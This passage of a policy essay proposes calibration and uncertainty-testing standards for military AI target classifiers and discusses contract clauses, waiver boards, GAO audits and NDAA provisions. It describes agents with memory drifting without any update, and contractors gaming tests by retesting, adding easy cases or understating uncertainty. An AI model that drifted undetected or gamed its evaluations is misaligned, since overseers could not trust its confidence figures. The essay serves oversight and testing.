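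After a model update, the evaluator should repeat the test on data that the developer still hasn't seen. A new version number shouldn't be the only trigger for retesting, because an AI agent with a memory can change its behaviour without any update, as Richard and colleagues point out. This already matters to the Pentagon, which in June 2026 launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options.

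One method they review is to keep a frozen copy of the system as it was when approved. Testers replay a sample of live inputs through the copy and compare its answers with those of the system in use. They first have to run the copy repeatedly on the same inputs, because such agents can give different answers each time and testers could mistake this normal variation for drift.

Classifiers need field monitoring too. If analysts check a random 100 of the outputs marked about 95%, they should find about five errors. Suppose the rule is to suspend the 95% figure if they find ten or more. A sound classifier will trigger the rule by chance about 3% of the time, and one whose accuracy on these outputs has fallen to 85% will trigger it about 94% of the time. The sample has to be random because analysts who check only the vehicles that are easy to revisit may miss the conditions in which the classifier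 fails.

The ban on placeholder numbers rules out codes such as the 9999999 metres used in Cursor on Target. "Not assessed" should be a separate entry that gives a reason, and it must be distinguishable from a blank field.

### One complete record

Here is a record for one vehicle on the drone's road.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | Vehicle 7 is a missile launcher |
| Form and value | Probability: launcher 80%, fuel truck 15%, crane 5% |
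| Condition | Assumes one of these three types; chance of any other type not assessed (no test data) |
| Assumed mix | Launchers are 1 vehicle in 10 (intelligence estimate of 2 December 2026) |
| Position | Grid reference, with a 95% circle of radius 12 metres |
| Link to a known unit | Missile battery 3; not assessed (no test data); analyst last checked the unit's entry on 14 May 2026 |
| Kind of content | Inference by software from one video frame |
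| Source | Drone 12, daylight camera 2, flight 417, frame 88,214 |
| Time of observation | 5 December 2026, 09:42:10 UTC |
| Model version | Classifier 4.2, with temperature scaling |
| Tested conditions | Northern region, daylight, no snow, 1,000 to 3,000 metres altitude, no netting |
| Unfamiliarity alarm | Off; in tests it caught 80% of withheld vehicle types and flagged 5% of familiar ones |
| Test evidence | 190 of 240 vehicles marked 75–85% were launchers (79%); 60 flights, same mix as assumed |
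| Shared sources | Position comes from the same frame; radar classifier 2 has the same training labels; correlations unknown |
| Expiry | 1 March 2027, or any change of model, camera or region |

A receiver can do much more with this record than with a bare 80%. If new intelligence suggests that only 1 vehicle in 20 is a launcher, the probability falls to about 65%, which no longer meets a 75% minimum. A crew that sees netting on the vehicle knows that the test results don't apply. And because the record shows that nobody has assessed the link to the missile battery, the software can't give the commander a single percentage for the whole identification.

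### Fixing the method or the performance

A standard can require a method, such as conformal prediction or an ensemble of five networks, or it can require a result and let the developer choose the method. The proposal BSI posted for civilian AI leans towards requiring methods. It would describe the main approaches to uncertainty quantification and set requirements for developing and using them.

A rule that requires a particular method is easy to check, since an official can confirm that the software runs five networks without having to collect any images. It also helps when there are too few cases for a test. But a sound method can produce wrong figures, as ordinary conformal prediction did under severe shift. The required method would also become outdated, and it might suit a classifier but not a language model.

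A performance-based rule catches wrong figures whatever method produced them, and it lets suppliers adopt a better method as soon as one exists. Its drawbacks are the cost of the test data and the incentive for suppliers to do well on the test instead of in the field.

For targeting systems, it is better to fix the evaluator's method and leave the developer's open. The developer should still have to disclose the method, because an evaluator who knows that a figure is a raw softmax score knows which faults to look for. Two other civilian projects, both from ISO/IEC, could eventually supply parts of the test. *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* is a draft standard on choosing and applying statistical methods. *Reliability assessment of AI systems*, a working draft since May 2026, covers measures of reliability and a statistical procedure for assessing it. If no adequate test is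 possible, as with many rare targets, the entry should be "not assessed", whatever method produced the number.

### Vague answers and easy tests

A contractor can meet a performance rule while providing little information, by giving long lists of labels, wide intervals or just the base rate, or by passing nearly every case to the crew. The contract should therefore set a maximum average length for lists and width for intervals, a minimum improvement on the base rate's Brier score, and a minimum share of cases answered. It should also limit how often "not assessed" can be used for the outputs it lists.

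Buyers who set a limit on uncertainty can give contractors a reason to understate it. Darling and colleagues, for example, give a sample requirement that a system "must maintain uncertainty below 0.3" in specified weather. A limit of this kind is safe only if the system must also pass a test of calibration.

Easy test cases can make a classifier's average error look low even when it does badly on hard ones. If a classifier has a calibration error of 5 points on 1,000 military vehicles, adding 9,000 family cars that it labels perfectly brings the error down to half a point. The evaluator should choose the cases and report the hard groups separately. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) also proposes estimating how common each condition will be in use and re-weighting the test results to match. For example, a test with 2% errors on 800 clear images and 20% on 200 snowy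 ones has a raw error rate of 5.6%. If half the missions will take place in snow, the re-weighted rate is 11%.

Contractors can also pass by retaking the test until they succeed. A system that should fail has a 5% chance of passing one test at 95% confidence, but a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20. The evaluator should record every attempt, use new test cases each time, and require stronger evidence after a failure.

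Thresholds also need to be set before the test. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues set theirs afterwards, at the level that catches every under-age person in the test, and acknowledge that this can make a system look more reliable than it is. A test also has to count both the under-age people a system misses and the adults it wrongly stops. In their simulation, with 600 under-age cases, the threshold that caught all of them also stopped 29% of adults.

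## How acquisition could enforce a standard

A company has to follow a military standard only if it has signed a contract that cites the standard, and the government receives the test results only if the contract also requires them. Enforcement therefore depends on a series of officials who decide whether to put the standard in a contract, check compliance and keep the standard in the contract.

### From a published document to a contract

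Under the Defense Standardization Program, one military office drafts a standard, circulates it to the other services and industry for comment, and publishes it in a database. A programme office that wants to use the standard then needs three more documents:

- A *statement of work* tells the contractor what to do, for instance to test a classifier's probabilities under a named edition of the standard.
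- A *data item description* sets out what a report must contain.
- A *contract data requirements list* (CDRL) orders the report, with a delivery date and a recipient.

If a contract requires the test but not the report, the contractor can run the test and withhold the results. The contract also has to specify data rights, or the programme office may receive a report that it can't pass to an outside evaluator.

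*Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (Nagy, 2022), a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, reports that buyers had little guidance on what information about AI to order and no official guidance on how to judge training data. Nagy's proposals come from a two-year project, funded by the Navy's ordnance safety office, that mocked up the software for two delivery robots and their route planner.

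Nagy would use the CDRL to require an AI Development Plan with five documents. They cover the reasons for using AI at all, the fit between the training data and the mission, measurements of the data, readiness for testing, and missing or sparse data. Many entries are questions the contractor answers in writing, such as whether an outside body will check the system's success rate, and others are numbers. In one exercise, the buyer's staff rank the features that matter most in the mission and compare that ranking with how often each feature appears in the training data. In Nagy's example, the comparison scores 8.3 out of 10.

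The results of an uncertainty test would fit naturally in the measurement report. But well-chosen training data do not guarantee calibrated probabilities, and a contractor can answer written questions well and still deliver a poor classifier, so the government would also need its own test.

### One clause from requirement to update

Suppose the Air Force wants a classifier for its drones and writes this clause: "On at least 2,000 vehicles that the developer has never seen, filmed by day in the northern region, the classifier's Brier score must be at least 25% better than that of always predicting the base rate." Of the invented classifiers described earlier, A would pass with 33%, while B and C would fail with 20% and 0%.

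| Stage | What happens to the clause | Who checks it | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Operators name the outputs they will act on, and programme engineers and testers write the clause | The service's requirements staff | Any of these people, by leaving it out |
| Solicitation | The contracting officer publishes the measure, the limit and the conditions, but not the test images | Lawyers and the team that compares bids | The programme manager, by amending the solicitation |
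| Contract | The winning company accepts the clause, the data items and a price | The contracting officer | The contracting officer, through a signed change |
| Developmental test | Government testers run the withheld images, and the company fixes faults | The programme office | The programme manager, by accepting a shortfall |
| Operational test | Crews use the system in realistic missions | The service's independent test organisation and, for major programmes, the Pentagon's test director | The acquisition executive, by fielding the system despite a poor report |
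| Fielding | The acquisition executive approves the system for stated conditions | Commanders and safety officials | The acquisition executive, by widening the conditions |
| Update | The company announces a new version, and testers repeat the test | The programme office | The programme manager, by calling the change minor |

The clause is most vulnerable before the solicitation, when an official can drop it without requesting a waiver or leaving a record, and after fielding, when the programme may have no money left for new tests. A standard could reduce both risks by requiring a signed reason for leaving out a tested figure, and by requiring the original contract to price each retest.

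A standard also needs a rule for systems that narrowly miss its threshold. If the classifier improves on the base rate by 22%, the programme manager could wait for a fix, reject the system, or field it on condition that an analyst confirms every label. Officials would probably waive a standard more often if it did not allow conditional fielding.

### The lesson of 1994

Acquisition reformers have distrusted military standards for decades. In June 1994, Defense Secretary William Perry told the services to describe the performance they wanted and to prefer commercial standards. Programmes then needed a waiver to cite most military specifications. Perry complained that detailed specifications raised costs and kept the Pentagon from buying the best commercial technology, especially in electronics. The Pentagon dropped the rule in 2005, so programmes can now cite military standards without a waiver.

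Inflexibility was a particular problem for software standards. Nagy lists several that "have come and gone" because of it, including DOD-STD-2167A and MIL-STD-498. For example, a standard could be written for developers who finished each stage before starting the next, when many had begun to work in short, repeated cycles. He therefore prefers contract documents that a programme can adapt.

A UQ standard that specified the test but not the developer's method would be close to what Perry asked for. It would not resolve his concern about cost, because a commercial company may still decide that a special military test isn't worth the trouble.

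### Testing rules and the waiver board

In December 2024, the Pentagon issued DoD Manual 5000.101, which sets rules for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A February 2025 guidebook covers developmental tests, but it is only advisory.

Directive 3000.09 adds a review for autonomous weapons. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that three senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development and three before fielding. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. The directive applies to weapons, so a tool that only recommends targets to a person can fall outside it.

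Fewer people now enforce these rules. In May 2025, Secretary Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test director from 94 to 46 and ended the office's contractor support. The office can still ask for a calibration test, but it has fewer statisticians and engineers to check one. In November 2025, Hegseth began placing programmes under portfolio acquisition executives, who can make trade-offs among cost, schedule and performance across related systems. One such executive could decide whether every drone contract keeps a UQ clause.

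Hegseth's January 2026 strategy makes requirements easier to remove. It orders the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board. The board has "authority to waive non-statutory requirements", and the strategy does not oblige it to publish its waivers. In the speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that the department now treats barriers in testing and contracting as operational risks.

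The board could waive a UQ standard that rested only on Pentagon policy. A waiver would not itself change a signed contract, but the programme office could then negotiate the UQ clause away or leave it out of the next contract.

Congress has also loosened the rules for testing. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*, the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 created an alternative test and evaluation pathway for new capabilities. This pathway is not necessarily less rigorous, and a quick calibration test on withheld images could fit into it more easily than a long field trial.

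### What GAO found in ten AI uses

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Pentagon applies its own principles for responsible AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reports that the Chief Digital and AI Office writes guidance for the whole department, and the services and agencies carry it out. Officials had counted 378 AI uses by February 2026.

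GAO asked ten services, agencies and commands about one AI use each. The selection included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the results:

| Question | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Did any requirements for the system match the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI? | Four said none did |
| Had the office identified operational risks? | Six yes, four no |
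| Will anyone monitor the outputs continuously after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |
| Had the organisation set up, or begun to set up, an oversight body? | Nine yes |

The results suggest that creating a committee is easier than writing a requirement. Each of the weaker answers would also undermine a UQ clause. An evaluator can't choose the important groups of test cases if nobody has identified the risks, and new errors can't make a figure expire early if nobody is counting them.

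GAO warns that ten cases cannot represent the whole department. The survey ran from June to August 2025, so the answers can't show what the January strategy changed, although GAO updated its case summaries to March 2026. The published results do not cover whether any system's confidence figures were right.

GAO found that the office responsible for overseeing responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Officials thought the office was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. That reorganisation followed a change in August 2025, when the Chief Digital and AI Office began to report to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. A complaint from the overseers about a waiver would therefore go first to the official who sets up the waiver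 board.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the staff shortage and establish a charter for its responsible AI council, which did not meet from late 2024 to August 2025. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations. Neither would create a testing requirement, but a standard needs people who can answer questions about it.

### Would a standard survive without a statute?

The standard would probably survive as a document, but probably not as a requirement on most programmes while the January strategy is in force. The board could waive it, and programme managers have little reason to defend it because their leaders measure them on speed and usage.

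The Cursor on Target message format is a partial counterexample. It spread because it was useful, even though its error fields often held no real figure. A data field can stay in use without a law if it is useful, but usefulness is less likely to sustain an expensive test whose result may embarrass the programme that pays for it.

The fiscal 2026 act already provides a legal basis for something stronger. Section 1533 requires a team led by the Chief Digital and AI Officer to write a standard assessment framework for the Pentagon's AI models, including performance standards and testing procedures. The framework is due by June 2027, and assessments of major systems are due by January 2028. The team could include calibration tests in the framework without a new law.

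It could also leave them out, because Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress set no performance thresholds and left important terms undefined. A "major" system must also have at least 500 users a year in the department. A target classifier used by 200 analysts could miss that threshold and still affect thousands of strikes, whereas an office chatbot would easily meet it.

Two other sections of the act could serve as models. Section 1513 requires a security framework for AI and directs the Pentagon to apply it to contractors by amending its procurement regulations or by similar action. Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09, giving the reason and the expected duration. A law on UQ could combine these by binding contractors and requiring the Pentagon to report any waiver to Congress.

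The drafts for fiscal 2027 are more relevant. The cyber subcommittee's text in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would extend the Pentagon's weapons policy to AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about force. It would require auditability, operational testing in proportion to risk, and procedures for fielding systems quickly after a model changes. These requirements do not mention calibration or uncertainty. Another section would set a goal of deploying AI systems on the department's central platforms within 30 days of public release, but would also require a registry of versions and performance.

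The Senate committee's draft largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed (no relation to Major Reed's proposal), according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That bill would write requirements for reviewing and verifying military AI into permanent law. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) also has a section headed "Derived sourcing requirements for artificial intelligence outputs". Judging by its title, this section is closer than the other provisions to Major Reed's metadata, although the source of an output is not the same as its uncertainty.

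*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) interprets both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. Neither bill was law yet when the House and Senate released new versions on 8 December. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two bills still differed.

If a statute set a figure such as "95% coverage", the figure could become outdated and be hard to amend, but a statute without figures would leave the Pentagon free to set weak ones. The best approach is probably a short statute that requires testing of any uncertainty figures people use to make decisions about force, with the measures and limits set in a technical standard. The statute would also need a waiver for emergencies, because without one it could keep a tool that would clearly reduce mistaken strikes out of use.

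### Britain, NATO and European military aviation

In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936) tells defence organisations how to put the ministry's ethical principles for AI into practice, and makes named senior officers responsible for doing so. As a joint service publication (JSP), it binds the ministry's staff, but it applies to suppliers only when its requirements are written into their contracts, usually alongside standard defence conditions and technical defence standards.

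A British project team could therefore insist on the same Brier score clause as the Air Force, and would face the same problem if it forgot to order the test report. The advantage of the British approach is that a named officer has to answer for the AI even when the contract has no such clause. But that officer can accept a weak argument from a supplier as easily as a programme manager can waive a test.

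Britain's safety practice partly fills the gap. Under Defence Standard 00-056, a contract can require a supplier to present a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. The safety case could include calibration test results as evidence, and the supplier would then have to explain why its figures are good enough. This approach is more flexible than a fixed limit, but it makes suppliers harder to compare.

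In February 2023, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a standard for certifying that AI projects follow the alliance's principles of responsible use, and planned to finish within the year. NATO cannot put such a certificate into national contracts, so members have to adopt it themselves, as with its 95% circle for navigation. The 1986 agreement on that circle specified which number to report, but principles such as "reliability" need much more interpretation before anyone can test them.

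European military aviation has a stricter model. The European Defence Agency coordinates common airworthiness requirements, which take legal effect when a country adopts them. Under these rules, a military authority approves an aircraft's design before the aircraft enters service. The design organisation has to classify each later change as minor or major, and the authority approves the major ones.

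That classification would suit AI updates. A new colour for the display could be minor. Retraining the classifier would be major, because it can change every probability, even if the company describes it as routine maintenance. The drawback is delay, and aviation authorities usually deal with designs that change much less often than commercial AI models do. Europe's civilian rules would not cover these updates, because the EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

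### Commercial models

When the Pentagon buys a commercial model, the vendor controls the model's internals and may replace the model within months. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Air Force told GAO in a survey that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or model characteristics.

Secrecy is a weak excuse for refusing a calibration test, because the evaluator needs the inputs, the outputs, the stated probabilities and the true answers, but not the model's weights or training code. Secrecy is a better excuse, and a more serious obstacle, when the evaluator asks whether the test images were in the training data or whether two suppliers trained on the same labels. A company could answer those questions confidentially to an independent evaluator, though the evaluator would have few ways to check the answers.

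A contract for a commercial model would need several terms that an ordinary software licence may lack:

- The company names the exact version in use and gives notice before changing it.
- The old version stays available until the new one passes the test.
- The model reports a probability or a set of labels for each output that the contract lists.
- The test runs on computers that the government controls, or the company agrees not to keep the test data. Otherwise the withheld images could end up in the next model's training set.
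- The government may share the results with other programmes.

Frequent updates add to the labelling work that the test requires. If the Pentagon installed a new model every month and labelled 500 new vehicles for each, at five minutes per vehicle, analysts would spend 500 hours a year on one classifier. Reusing images that the company has never seen would save most of that time.

The January strategy affects the bargaining by rewarding delivery within 30 days, which gives a company more reason to release a model quickly than to calibrate it carefully. It also requires AI contracts to include standard "any lawful use" language within 180 days. This removes companies' restrictions on how the military may use a model, including any that a company set because it knew the model was unreliable at a task. The government must then do more to find out where the model fails.

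The strategy also directs programme managers to require modular interfaces, documented well enough for another company to connect its software without the main contractor's help. This is useful because a buyer who can replace a badly calibrated model has much more influence over its supplier. The interface could include an uncertainty field.

Adding a UQ clause to procurement regulations would also leave a gap, because the Pentagon buys many experimental systems through "other transactions", flexible agreements that lie outside most of those regulations. Officials would have to write the clause into each agreement, and they may not know which terms worked elsewhere. In separate work on how agencies buy AI, GAO found that the Pentagon's policies did not require it to collect lessons on matters such as data rights and testing terms.

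### Five options

| Option | What it would bind | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The Pentagon and, through regulations, its contractors | Years of negotiation, and slow correction of mistakes |
| Binding military standard | Contractors whose contracts cite it | Labelled data and testers for every system covered |
| Interface standard | The format and meaning of the uncertainty fields | Little money, but many fields may say "not assessed" |
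| Guidance | Nobody | Little money, and easy to ignore |
| Pilot in one mission area | A few contracts | A delay before other programmes benefit |

Major Reed prefers the binding standard because she doubts that contractors will produce the metadata without one. The work it would require depends heavily on its scope. If each of the 378 uses that officials counted needed a test set that took 1,000 hours to label, the total would be 378,000 hours, or about 210 years of work for one analyst. Many of those uses are not classifiers, so this is a rough upper figure for labelling alone, but it shows why a universal test would be hard to staff.

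Senators Coons and Jack Reed want permanent law on the review and verification of military AI in general. Their approach is the most likely to survive the waiver board, but neither has proposed a UQ standard. Testing specialists tend to prefer guidance and assurance cases, because a target detector and a maintenance tool need different evidence. Nagy also favours documents that a programme can adapt, after watching rigid software standards fail.

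An interface standard should be the easiest option for Hegseth's department to accept, because it fits the order for modular systems and causes no delay. No official has endorsed one for uncertainty. It would at least keep one supplier's softmax score from being mistaken for another's tested probability, provided that suppliers had to label which they were reporting.

A trial could appeal to both the testers and the advocates of speed, since both want to learn from early use. Drone video would suit it because the metadata format already has confidence fields, analysts can label the footage, and a crew can often look at a vehicle again. The Air Force could put the clause into some contracts and not others for a year, then compare the number of wrong labels that reached a target list, the hours of testing and the delay to each update. There would be little reason to extend the clause if it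 delayed every update by two weeks and revealed no problems that ordinary accuracy tests missed. Its supporters would have a much stronger case to take to Congress if the required tests exposed a program as overconfident as the missile recogniser that the Air Force tested in 2021.
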